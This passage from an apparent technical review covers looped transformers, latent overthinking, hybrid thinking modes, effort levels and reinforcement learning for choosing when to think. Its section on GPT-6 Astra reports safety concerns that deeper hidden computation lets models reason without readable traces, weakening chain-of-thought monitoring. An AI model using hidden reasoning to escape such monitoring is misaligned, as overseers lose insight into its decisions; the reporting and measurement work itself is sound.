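where *f* is a block of *L* layers, *R* is the number of loops and *h*ᵣ is the model's internal state after loop *r*. The effective depth is

*R* × *L*.

A block of 20 layers that runs three times has the same effective depth as an ordinary stack of 60 layers, but the model stores only 20 layers' worth of parameters. Three loops still take about three times as long as one, because each loop needs the previous loop's result. In a standard implementation, they also use three times as much memory for the stored results that later tokens look up.

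Some models repeat the whole stack of layers, and others repeat only a group in the middle. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) also considers running each layer several times before moving on to the next. Any layers before or after the loop run once and add to the total depth.

Looping can in theory replace a written trace. Saunshi and colleagues prove in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) that, for any ordinary transformer that writes *m* reasoning tokens, there is a looped transformer that produces the same result with *m* loops. Its block needs only a few more layers than the original model has, and its input needs *m* dummy tokens at the end. The dummy tokens provide space for intermediate results, and the loops provide the serial depth that dummy tokens alone lack. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a model.

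*Training-Free Looped Transformers* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated some of the middle layers of ordinary models without retraining them. Simple repetition usually made the models worse, so how the loops connect matters.

### Getting more from each loop

After every loop, the model has an internal state from which it could already predict the next token. Ordinary decoding throws away all but the last of these predictions. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, use the first one as well, in a method called LoopCD. They treat the first prediction as a weaker version of the last and push the choice of token further in the direction in which the loops have moved it:

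*z*′ = *z*_R + *ω*(*z*_R − *z*₁).

Here *z*₁ and *z*_R are a token's scores after the first and last loop, and *ω* sets how much weight the change between them gets. Suppose that, on the bat-and-ball question, the score for "10" falls from 3.0 after the first loop to 2.0 after the last, while the score for "5" rises from 1.0 to 1.8. Ordinary decoding would favour "10", which still has the higher final score. With *ω* = 0.5, "10" gets 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 and "5" gets 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.2, so the right answer now has the higher score.

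In one version, the strength depends on how close the contest is:

*ω* = *ω*_max × [1 − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities of the two leading tokens. This has the same form as De Neys's measure of human uncertainty, but in LoopCD a close contest only changes how strongly the first loop affects the choice. The number of loops stays the same.

LoopCD needs no training. It raised the accuracy of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a small looped model that also writes reasoning traces, from 61.88 to 73.33 percent on the 2024 AIME. That is three or four more of the 30 problems, averaged over sixteen attempts at each. On the 2025 AIME, accuracy rose from 49.58 to 56.88 percent. Better use of its hidden loops thus helped the model while it was also reasoning in text.

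Liu and colleagues also found that LoopCD with half the loops matched or beat the ordinary method with all of them, using 22.5 to 48.2 percent less computation. For at least one model, Huginn, much of that saving had little to do with LoopCD, because even without it Huginn scored almost the same on seven multiple-choice tests with 16 loops as with 32. The later loops helped more in programming, where they raised Huginn's score on one test from 20.12 to 23.17 percent.

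If easy tokens don't need all the loops, a model could stop early on those and save the full depth for hard ones. CosmicFish-HRM's variable number of steps is one example. An unrelated paper whose method is also called *LoopCD* (2026) reports that early stopping nearly doubled Huginn's speed in a test, from 5.09 to 10.06 tokens a second. Accuracy on GSM8K's school math problems stayed about the same, at 33.66 percent compared with 33.21.

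### When extra loops undo a correct answer

More loops can also make an answer worse. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026) calls this "latent overthinking", where "latent" means that it happens in the model's internal state, not in text. *LoopMTP* (2026) credits the idea to earlier work by Fu and colleagues. Li, Muhtar and colleagues studied very hard Sudoku puzzles with TRM, an existing looped model with about 7 million parameters. TRM isn't a language model. It takes a puzzle grid as input and returns a completed one.

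TRM solved 62.2 percent of the puzzles at an effective depth of 468 layers, but 58.1 percent at 1,872 layers. Li and colleagues read out the grid as the model worked and found that almost a fifth of the puzzles it had solved were wrong again 36 updates later. The model had kept changing cells that were already right.

They blame the rule that connects the loops. In TRM, the output of each loop completely replaces the previous state, so one bad update can wipe out a correct result. Their own model, InfiLoop, instead moves only part of the way towards each new output:

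*h*ₜ = *h*ₜ₋₁ + *γ*ₜ(*z*ₜ − *h*ₜ₋₁).

Here *h*ₜ is the state after step *t*, *z*ₜ is the new output and *γ*ₜ is a number between 0 and 1. When *γ*ₜ is 1, the new output replaces the old state, as in TRM. When *γ*ₜ is near 0, the state hardly changes. The model learns to score outputs, and *γ*ₜ is large when the new output scores well against the accumulated earlier ones. In the trained model, *γ*ₜ was small during unsuccessful search, rose when an output completed the puzzle and then fell again, which preserved the solution.

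InfiLoop reached 90.9 percent at the depth where TRM had fallen to 58.1 percent. It kept improving beyond 20,000 layer steps, and its best result was 97.9 percent. Among the puzzles that both models solved early, it lost no solutions in the next 36 updates. So deeper computation doesn't necessarily destroy correct answers, at least in this small model.

The same paper lists a score of zero for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and can write a long trace. The comparison is lopsided, because InfiLoop had trained on about a million variants of 1,000 Sudoku puzzles and could only solve Sudoku. Still, InfiLoop's result shows that a tiny network can carry out a very long computation without writing any of it down. It is still unknown whether large language models can use thousands of loops this way.

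### Training slow answers into a fast model

With distillation, a model instead does the slow work during training so that it can answer directly later. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*. They had a language model answer questions by slow methods, such as rephrasing the question before answering it. They kept answers that agreed across repeated attempts and discarded the intermediate text. Then they trained the same model to go straight from the question to the answer.

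Distillation worked for several slow methods. The distilled model gave better direct answers than it had before distillation, and it used less computation than the slow method. Distillation failed mainly on ordinary step-by-step reasoning for mathematics problems, where the model didn't learn to produce the answers without the steps.

That pattern fits what theory suggests, but it doesn't prove that depth was the obstacle. Distillation changes what the layers do but not how many there are. It can teach a model a shortcut, such as the formula for bat-and-ball questions, or help it interpret a question. But if a problem still needs more serial steps than the network has layers, distillation can't fit them all into one pass.

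People can improve in a similar way through long practice, and so can SOFAI's fast solver. In all these cases, a quick answer may depend on a lot of earlier work.

### GPT-6 Astra and reasoning without text

Looping became a public controversy in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used it in part of its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reports that some safety experts worried other companies would follow and use more and more loops, until people could no longer read how a model had reached its decisions. OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the technique to keep the reasoning readable. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still treated the architecture as rumour after the model's release.

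OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, the model can't be running its layers hundreds of times per token. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that it uses three or four loops. The post also repeats the argument that looping matters less than total depth, since 32 layers run twice give 64 layer steps, the same as 64 layers run once. In a separate note on Astra, Raschka writes that looping doesn't stop a model from writing a trace, though it may reduce the number of reasoning tokens the model needs, and that a larger ordinary model could have the same effect.

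Ryan Greenblatt, whom the post quotes, objects that with a looped model, OpenAI may be able to keep the number of loops low now and raise it later with little or no retraining, which isn't possible with an ordinary stack of layers. Published research gives some reason to doubt that raising it would be worthwhile. Huginn was trained with around 32 loops, but according to a literature summary in the post, larger looped models have used fewer. Ouro used four, and Loopie, the largest at 20 billion parameters, used two.

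One outside test suggests that Astra can do unusually long calculations without writing them down. Baert (2026), in *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, gave OpenAI models chains of small sums and had them give one final number without any reasoning tokens. One chain starts with a = 8, b = 9, c = 2 and d = 3, and continues with lines such as "b = b − d" and "d = a + 1". Each line can change a value that later lines use. Baert measured the chain length at which each model failed half the time. Astra managed chains about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model, and seven times as long as GPT-4.

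Astra turned out to be guessing some of the final results from statistical patterns, so Baert wrote new versions that made guessing harder. One used only swaps, much like the five-ball problem. All the models did worse, but Astra still led by a factor of about three.

Baert suspects that Astra may avoid the usual limit on serial depth. In some looped designs, the early loops for one token can use results from the late loops for the previous token. Serial depth could then grow with every token, including the filler tokens in Baert's prompts, without any result having to pass through readable text. No public evidence shows that Astra works this way, and a commenter notes that such a design would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statements.

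A modest increase in depth might be enough to explain the result. The post on Astra's architecture cites research on the longest problems a model can solve half the time without a reasoning trace, with length measured in human working time. That length doubled with every 1.3-fold increase in layers. If the relationship held, twice as many layers would allow problems about six times as long. The estimate is rough, though, and loops may add less than separate layers do. It also measures length in human working time rather than in lines, the measure used for Baert's chains.

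Better training can also help a model do more with the layers it has, so a short output need not mean shallow computation. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models which predict ordinary text better also solve more problems without a trace. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) and *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) both find that models are becoming more able to solve problems without visible reasoning. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng, reports that in the institute's tests Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take strong students about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

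## How is one model trained to work in both modes?

A hybrid reasoning model uses the same weights in direct mode and thinking mode, so its input has to indicate which mode to use. Developers offer three kinds of control. A switch turns the reasoning trace on or off, an effort level makes the model reason more or less, and a thinking budget limits the number of reasoning tokens.

### An on/off switch: Qwen3

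Alibaba's Qwen3 has the best-documented switch. Qwen (2025), in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, describes how the team trained its flagship models in four stages after pre-training:

1. The model learned to write long reasoning traces from examples. Qwen removed questions that an older model could answer correctly without a trace, so the remaining ones called for some work.
2. Reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems with checkable answers improved this reasoning, much as it did for DeepSeek-R1. The largest model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1 to 85.1 percent.
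3. "Thinking mode fusion" added direct mode.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task, and also rewarded the model for obeying the switch.

In the third stage, Qwen trained the model on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning. To preserve what the model had already learned, Qwen had it answer the first-stage questions again and used a selection of those answers as the examples with reasoning. The examples without reasoning covered a wider range of tasks, including translation, creative writing and role-play as well as mathematics and programming.

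All the examples used one template, which consisted of the user's message, a reasoning block with a marker at each end, and then the answer. In a thinking example, the message could contain the flag "/think", and the block held a full reasoning trace. In a direct example, the message contained "/no_think" and the block was empty. Some thinking examples had no flag, which made thinking the default. Other examples were long conversations with several flags at random points, and the model had to follow the latest one.

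Developers can also select direct mode by having the software write the empty block before the model produces anything, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes. With this method, they don't have to rely on the model to leave the block empty, as they do when a user types "/no_think". The reasoning block is already closed, so the model's first token belongs to the answer. On the bat-and-ball question, the model might go straight to a price, but it could also write out the algebra as part of its answer, because the empty block only removes the separate trace.

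Qwen tested the switch with conversations that contained randomly placed flags. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 88.7 out of 100 after the third stage and 98.9 after the fourth, so it learned most of the behaviour from the mixed examples, and training with rewards removed most of the remaining errors.

The smaller Qwen3 models learned both modes by distillation from the large ones. They first trained on the large models' answers in each mode. Then they generated their own answers in either mode, and training moved their token probabilities towards those of a large model. This took about a tenth of the computing time of the four-stage process.

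### Effort levels: gpt-oss

OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b have three reasoning levels: low, medium and high. A developer chooses one by adding a line such as "Reasoning: low" to the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's message. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI trained the models to support these levels, and a higher level makes the average trace longer.

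The model card doesn't describe the reward that OpenAI used. In principle, a developer can tie a word in the prompt to trace length by including it in every training attempt and charging a different price for tokens under each level:

reward = correctness − *λ* × (reasoning tokens ÷ 1,000),

where correctness is 1 or 0 and *λ* is the price. Suppose *λ* is 0.1 at "low" and 0 at "high", and the model solves a problem once with 1,000 reasoning tokens and once with 5,000. At "low", the short attempt earns 0.9 and the long one 0.5, so training favours the short one. At "high", both earn 1. A quick wrong answer earns slightly less than zero at "low", so the model gains nothing by stopping before it has a solution. After many such problems, the word "low" in the prompt makes short traces more likely.

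An effort level trained this way influences how long the model tends to reason but doesn't fix the length. *BiasTrace* (2026) ran gpt-oss-120b on questions designed to reveal social bias, and the model's reasoning traces averaged 24 tokens at low effort and 86 at medium. The median at low effort was zero, so at least half of the answers had no trace. By contrast, OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b used more than 20,000 reasoning tokens on average for AIME problems.

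### Thinking budgets: cutting off or planning ahead

The simplest way to enforce a budget is to interrupt the model. When a Qwen3 trace reaches the limit, the software stops it and inserts a sentence, written in the model's voice, saying that the user's time is limited and it has to answer now. The software then adds the marker that ends the reasoning block, and the model answers from what it has written so far. Qwen didn't train the model to answer from partial traces. The team attributes this ability to thinking mode fusion, since a model that has learned to answer after both full and empty traces can also answer after a partial one.

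Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, introduced a similar method called budget forcing, which can also make a trace longer. They trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. Their software shortens a trace by adding the end marker, and lengthens one by replacing the model's end marker with the word "Wait". In one example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry", but after "Wait" is added, it rereads the question and counts three.

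On the 2024 AIME, lengthening the traces raised the model's score from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems (50 to 56.7 percent). The gains levelled off at around six uses of "Wait", and blocking the end marker too often could make the model repeat itself in a loop. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaces "Wait" with a new token that the model learns through reinforcement learning.

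Muennighoff and colleagues also tried stating the limit in the prompt. When the limit was in tokens, the model stayed within it in only two of five test runs, because it couldn't reliably count its own tokens even after training. When the limit was in steps of about 100 tokens each, the model stayed within it in three of five. When the prompt allowed fewer steps, the model made each step longer and wrote about the same amount in total.

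ByteDance's Seed-OSS, released in August 2025, avoids the counting problem by keeping a tally in the trace. ByteDance Seed's *Seed-OSS-36B-Base-woSyn* (2025) gives an example with a budget of 512 tokens. The model starts on the problem, then writes that it has used 129 tokens and has 383 left. As it continues, it writes two more updates, first with 258 used and 254 left, then with 393 used and 119 left. When the budget runs out, it writes that it has no tokens left and begins the answer. It can also stop earlier if it finishes reasoning.

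ByteDance Seed trained the model extensively on reasoning budgets that are multiples of 512 tokens, and advises users to choose those. A budget of zero produces a direct answer, and the team recommends using zero instead of any budget below 512. If the user sets no budget, the model can reason without a length limit.

If a model has information about its limit, it can adjust its reasoning to fit, for instance by using a shorter method or skipping a final check. Otherwise, its trace may be cut off before it has worked out the answer. On the bat-and-ball question, the cut could come just after the equation *b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10, so the model would have to solve for *b* without writing the remaining steps in its trace.

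Even a cut at zero tokens can differ from direct mode. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tested open models on questions about images and video, and cut their reasoning traces at various lengths without telling the models. For Qwen3.8-27B and some of Google's Gemma models, the thinking-mode prompt contains an extra line or flag. With that prompt and an empty trace, these models scored 2.0 to 6.4 points lower than in direct mode, although they wrote no reasoning in either case.

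*Sanzaru* (2026) shows how much a cap can reduce performance on a longer task. It tested Qwen-3.8-Flash in a game where a team of AI agents has to take the right actions on a bomb. The teams won 20.4 percent of games with thinking off, 30.6 percent with a cap of 4,096 tokens and 59.7 percent with no cap. Compared with no thinking, capped thinking reduced timeouts from 75 to 41 but increased losses due to wrong actions from 97 to 109. The experiment doesn't separate the harm of stopping at an arbitrary point from the harm of having less reasoning.

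Some models still need a limit on how long they reason. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that small Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion parameters, sometimes never stopped reasoning. Without a limit, they scored close to zero because they filled all the available space before answering, so the testers cut them off at about 32,000 tokens. The testers suspect that the smallest models had too little reinforcement learning on their own attempts, since the larger ones stop much more reliably.

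### The controls on sale in late 2026

Anthropic used to let developers set a thinking budget in tokens for Claude, but now recommends effort levels. *Effort*, its guide for developers, lists five levels: low, medium, high, extra-high and max. It calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". A developer who needs a firm limit can still cap the total output, including both reasoning and reply.

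Effort affects how much Claude does as well as how much it reasons. At lower effort levels, Claude calls fewer tools, such as web search or a program that runs code, and writes shorter instructions to them. Effort also changes how many files Claude reads and how many steps it takes before it reports back (Hallie, 2026, *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*). On Claude Fable 5.2, effort barely changes the length of the final reply, so Anthropic advises users who want a shorter reply to ask for one in the prompt.

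A second feature, adaptive thinking, lets Claude decide for each request whether to write a trace. According to Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking*, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at low effort, almost always thinks at high effort, and always thinks at the two levels above. Developers can't turn adaptive thinking off on Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5, so neither model has a guaranteed direct mode. They can turn it off on Claude Haiku 5.5 at high effort or below. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has a setting that skips the thinking before a response, which also works only at high effort or below.

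Users can also ask for more or less thinking in an ordinary message, but this is less reliable. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* suggests adding "Answer directly without deliberating" to discourage it. In Anthropic's tests, that sentence didn't stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

OpenAI's levels for GPT-5.6 mostly change how much the model reasons. The exception is the Ultra setting that Raschka describes, which adds parallel workers. The main controls compare as follows:

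| Control | Settings | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's effort levels | Low, medium, high, extra-high, max | How often and how long Claude reasons, and how many tool calls and steps it makes |
| OpenAI's effort levels for GPT-5.6 | Five or six per model | How much the model reasons |
| OpenAI's Ultra setting | On top of effort similar to Max | The number of parallel workers |
| Google's effort levels for Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low, medium, high | How much the model reasons |

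The same thinking level can mean different things on different models. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on business data, ran models at four levels from low to extra-high. OpenAI's GPT-6 models offer all four. Gemini 3.8 Flash treats extra-high as high, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash treat medium as high. GLM 5.3 Flash treats both low and medium as high, so switching it from high to low has no effect. A level can also change between versions of a model. Anthropic warns that the same level produces different amounts of thinking on Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5.

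### Why Qwen separated the modes again

Alibaba dropped Qwen3's hybrid design within a few months. In July 2025, it announced that it would train direct and thinking models separately to get the best quality from each, according to ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning*. It then released the models in pairs. *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507* (Willison, 2025) calls this a reversal of the April design.

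Junyang Lin, a former leader of the Qwen team, writes in the essay *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking* that the two modes need different training data and have conflicting goals. Businesses that label documents or rewrite text in bulk want short, cheap answers in a fixed format. A thinking model does better when training rewards it for using more tokens and exploring alternatives. If developers don't choose the mixture of data carefully, the reasoning traces become bloated and indecisive, and the direct answers become less reliable and more expensive. Many customers wanted only the direct mode, so a merged model offered them little.

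In Qwen's own tests, the 32-billion-parameter model's thinking mode got slightly worse at maths and programming between the second and fourth stages of training. Its score fell from 83.8 to 81.4 percent on the 2024 AIME, a drop of less than one problem in 30, and from 68.4 to 65.7 on a programming test. Over the same period, its score for following instructions rose from 73.0 to 85.0. Qwen suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills. If so, a thinking-only model with the same broad training might have lost as much.

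The separate models did score higher. In ByteDance Seed's tests, the 30-billion-parameter thinking model from July scored 87.7 percent on the 2024 AIME and 81.3 percent on the 2025 AIME, while the 32-billion-parameter hybrid scored 82.7 and 73.3 percent. But the July models were also newer, and Qwen had increased the thinking length of at least the largest one, so separation may explain only part of the gain.

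Training both modes together can also help keep direct answers short. Lai and Nissim (2026), in *TACLer*, used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters in both modes at once, and compared it at an early stage with a copy trained only in direct mode. Across four mathematics tests, the jointly trained model averaged about 48 percent in direct mode, compared with about 52 percent for the direct-only model, but its answers were about a third shorter. The direct-only model made up for the missing reasoning trace by putting more of its working into the answer.

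Joint training didn't seem to hurt the thinking mode. The jointly trained model gained 11.2 points over the original model in thinking mode, compared with 10.5 for a model trained only in that mode, although the order of easy and hard problems also differed between the two. Lai and Nissim found that the model trained only in thinking mode improved in direct mode too. So the modes can share skills, at least on mathematics problems and in a very small model. Lin's concern was mostly about everyday business tasks, which this experiment didn't cover.

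Other companies combined the modes. Anthropic has argued since Claude 3.7 Sonnet that reasoning should be part of a single model, and DeepSeek moved to a hybrid with V3.1. Qwen has since returned to the idea. *S1Arena-MM* includes versions of Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8 that can run with thinking on or off. Lin thinks a successful merger needs a smooth range of effort and, ideally, a model that chooses the right amount itself. Qwen3.8-27B comes closer to this because it also has an effort setting.

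## How does a model learn to decide whether to think?

A hybrid model can set its own mode by writing a mode token first and continuing accordingly. Because this choice is a prediction, training can improve it. Other systems leave the choice to a separate router. Choosing before any reasoning is hard because, as *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) points out, the model has only the question to go on, whereas a method that decides when to stop reasoning can also use the reasoning written so far.

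### Learning from attempts in both modes

Developers usually teach a model when to think through reinforcement learning, often with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1. GRPO has the model attempt each question several times and scores each attempt against the others. If some attempts start in direct mode and others in thinking mode, training on these scores also changes the probability of the token that selects each mode.

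Suppose a model tries the bat-and-ball question four times in each mode, and answers correctly once in direct mode and all four times in thinking mode. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean reward across the eight attempts is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt a score of about +0.77 and each wrong one about −1.29. The direct attempts average −0.77 and the thinking attempts +0.77, so training makes the model more likely to think on this question.

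On "2 + 2", all eight attempts would be correct and all their scores would be zero, so the model would learn nothing about which mode to use. To make it prefer the mode that uses less computation, developers also have to reward shorter responses and decide how much accuracy they would give up for them.

### AdaptThink's bonus for skipping the trace

In *AdaptThink*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) started with two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that always wrote a reasoning trace. The prompt opens a reasoning block. If the model's first token is the marker that closes the block, the trace is empty and the model answers directly. Any other first token starts a trace.

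In a preliminary test, they ran the larger model in both modes on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. Direct answers were about as accurate as thinking on the three easiest levels, and slightly more accurate on the easiest. So they trained the models to answer directly as often as possible without becoming less accurate overall. Each attempt gets the score

*A* = *δd* + *r* − *r*_ref,

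where *d* is 1 for a direct attempt and 0 for a thinking one, and *r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The bonus *δ* was 0.05 in the main experiments. The last term, *r*_ref, is the original model's average accuracy on that question, measured over 16 attempts before training.

The original accuracy counts equally against both modes, so direct attempts score better on average when

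direct accuracy + *δ* > thinking accuracy.

If thinking accuracy is 98 percent, training favours direct answers only when their accuracy exceeds 93 percent. For example, if the original model also solved the question 98 percent of the time, thinking attempts average 0. At 95 percent direct accuracy, direct attempts average 0.05 + 0.95 − 0.98 = +0.02, so training favours answering directly. At 90 percent, they average −0.03, so training favours thinking.

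Training reinforces direct attempts only if their accuracy plus the bonus also exceeds the original model's accuracy. If training had reduced thinking accuracy to 90 percent and direct accuracy were 92 percent, direct attempts would still average −0.01, so training would not reinforce them.

The original models never skipped the reasoning trace, so they would have had no direct attempts to learn from. Zhang and colleagues forced the first token to make half of the 16 attempts at each question direct and half thinking. With eight attempts per mode, one mistake changes a mode's accuracy by 12.5 points. In a single training step, the bonus therefore mostly matters when the two modes are equally accurate, and the 93 percent threshold applies only on average over many attempts.

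The larger model gave these results:

| Test | Accuracy, always thinking (%) | Accuracy, AdaptThink (%) | Tokens, always thinking | Tokens, AdaptThink | Direct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.0 | 682 | 309 | 99.6 |
| MATH500 | 90.2 | 92.0 | 3,674 | 1,875 | 76.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 53.5 | 55.6 | 10,306 | 8,599 | 6.3 |

Averaged over the three tests, this model's responses were 40 percent shorter and the smaller model's were 53 percent shorter. Accuracy rose by 2.3 and 2.4 points, respectively. Some of that gain probably came from the extra mathematics training, which the original models did not have.

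The smaller model's accuracy rose most, by 5.5 points, with no bonus, and its responses were still 33 percent shorter. With a bonus of 0.1, its responses were 64.5 percent shorter, but its accuracy was 0.5 points below the original. So the bonus makes responses shorter but somewhat less accurate.

### Why training collapses into one mode

Training often produces a model that thinks about every question or about none, a failure known as mode collapse. The collapse reinforces itself because a mode that is rarely used is rarely compared with the other. If the probability of thinking falls to 1 percent, a group of 16 attempts has only a 15 percent chance of including at least one that uses thinking, so training rarely includes the comparison that could reveal that thinking helps.

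Whether a model ends up thinking or answering quickly depends on the starting model and the reward. When Zhang and colleagues let their model choose freely during training, it kept thinking every time. Fang, Ma and Wang (2025) saw the opposite in *Thinkless* with ordinary GRPO. They first taught their model to write both short and long answers, then rewarded correct short ones slightly more. Within 120 training steps, fewer than ten long answers remained.

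They blame the way GRPO weights tokens. It averages the training signal over all the tokens in an attempt, so if one mode token is followed by *T* other tokens, its weight is

1 / (*T* + 1).

The mode token has a weight of 1/501 in a direct answer of 500 tokens and 1/10,001 in a trace of 10,000 tokens, so the signal for choosing a mode is tiny compared with the signal for the other tokens. Because the thinking token also gets about a twentieth of the weight of the direct token, updates from short answers dominate.

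### Giving the mode token its own signal

Thinkless splits the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, into one part for the mode token and another for the rest of the answer. The mode token's weight is fixed at 1/1,000, whatever the answer's length. Without the split, it would have about the same weight in an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens, so the main change is that the mode token now counts equally in short and long attempts.

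A much larger weight, 0.5, made the model choose too early. Its direct answers were poor at first, so it sent questions to thinking mode before further training could improve those answers. With the smaller weight, the share of long answers rose at first, then fell as the short answers improved.

The trained 1.5-billion-parameter model used thinking on 13 percent of GSM8K problems, 52 percent of MATH-500 problems and all of the 2024 AIME problems. Compared with the original reasoning model, its accuracy changed by less than a percentage point on GSM8K and AIME but fell from 86.1 to 81.8 percent on MATH-500. Because it used thinking on every AIME problem, the drop in response length there, from 18,063 to 7,099 tokens, came entirely from shorter reasoning traces.

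Rewarding short answers can also penalize correct reasoning. Suppose all four attempts at a question are correct, with a reward of 1.1 for each of three direct answers and 1.0 for the one with a reasoning trace. GRPO scores the direct answers +0.58 and the trace −1.73, so training makes the whole trace less likely. A bonus of 0.001 instead of 0.1 would give the same scores, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the four rewards.

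Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* by calculating the scores (the "advantages") from correctness alone, then adding a small constant to the scores of correct direct answers. They call this step CPAS. In the example, the correct trace now scores zero.

A second step, LAGR, changes how much long answers count. Each token gets a weight proportional to

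(length of its answer)^−*β*.

A *β* of 1 works much like GRPO, and a *β* of 0 gives every token the same weight. At the chosen value of 0.4, a token in a 500-token answer counts about 3.3 times as much as one in a 10,000-token answer, compared with 20 times at a *β* of 1. The method also multiplies the mode token's weight by ten, because without that boost the balance between modes hardly changed during training.

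Xu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model was 3.6 points more accurate on average than an always-thinking version and used 43.9 percent fewer tokens. They also trained AdaptThink and Thinkless from the same starting point. These used 39.9 and 41.6 percent fewer tokens, but on average AdaptThink was only as accurate as the always-thinking version, and Thinkless was half a point less accurate. In this comparison, which Xu and colleagues ran themselves, the new method's main advantage over the other two was accuracy.

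Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ADaPT*, go further and apply the efficiency reward only to the thinking token. All the later tokens are rewarded for correctness alone. The thinking token's extra reward is

−[*α*(*D* − *γ*) + (1 − *α*)(*D* − *T*)],

where *D* and *T* are the model's accuracy in direct and thinking mode. The first part asks whether direct answers meet a standard, *γ*, and the second whether thinking does better. The setting *α* balances the two. Take *α* and *γ* as 0.5. If direct accuracy is 90 percent and thinking accuracy 100 percent, the reward is −0.15, which discourages thinking. If they are 20 and 80 percent, it is +0.45.

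Like AdaptThink, ADaPT forces half of the attempts into each mode, but Li and colleagues found that this can block learning. GRPO limits the ratio between a token's current probability and the probability used to sample it, which is 0.5 for a forced mode token. If the model already gives thinking a probability of 0.9, the ratio is 1.8. This is above a typical limit of 1.2, so a successful trace could not raise the probability any further. Li and colleagues therefore use a different limit for the first token, which caps the size of the update but doesn't cancel it.

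One 7-billion-parameter model trained to decide whether to think averaged 62.7 percent on seven tests, using 1,031 tokens per answer. A version trained only for correctness averaged 63.3 percent, using 1,540 tokens. Users can make the finished model think more or less often by adjusting the probability at which it enters thinking mode.

### Keeping both modes in the samples

Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *AdaThinking-E*, rely on the model's own uncertainty to produce attempts in both modes. They worked with questions about document images, where ordinary GRPO had collapsed to never thinking. Their measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the mode token,

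*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the probability of thinking. Entropy is 1 when the modes are equally likely, about 0.47 when the split is 90 to 10, and 0 when the choice is certain. Training rewards high entropy at first, so the model tries both modes, and low entropy later, so it settles on one for each question.

The reward also depends on which mode is more accurate, but this comparison can be misleading when one mode has few attempts. If 13 of 15 thinking attempts are correct and the only direct attempt is also correct, direct mode appears more accurate, at 100 percent compared with 87. In such cases, the method favours the mode the model already uses more.

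Wang and colleagues say their model discovers when to think without human rules, but they build in some guidance. For example, the reward favours thinking when both modes do badly, and direct answers when both do well.

The finished 7-billion-parameter model thought before answering 24 percent of the questions in ChartQA, a test on reading charts, and 62 percent in the harder OCR-Reasoning. It scored 89.1 percent on ChartQA and 26.5 percent on OCR-Reasoning, slightly above the 88.5 and 26.1 percent it got when forced to think every time. When the researchers rewarded low entropy from the start, the model stopped thinking altogether. When they rewarded high entropy throughout, it thought before answering 76 percent of the easier questions but only 48 percent of the harder ones, the reverse of what they wanted.

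*Switch-Reasoner* (Fang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) treats thinking as a tool call, like a request to run a web search. The model either answers directly or calls a "thinking tool", which returns an instruction to reason before answering. To keep the model from collapsing into one mode, a controller tracks how often the model uses each mode and its accuracy in each. For example, if thinking is more accurate but the model mostly answers directly, the controller lowers the reward for direct answers in the next batch.

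For each question, the model makes several attempts in each mode. Training then encourages whichever mode did clearly better, and favors neither when the results are close. AdaptThink's bonus instead favors direct mode whenever the two modes tie.

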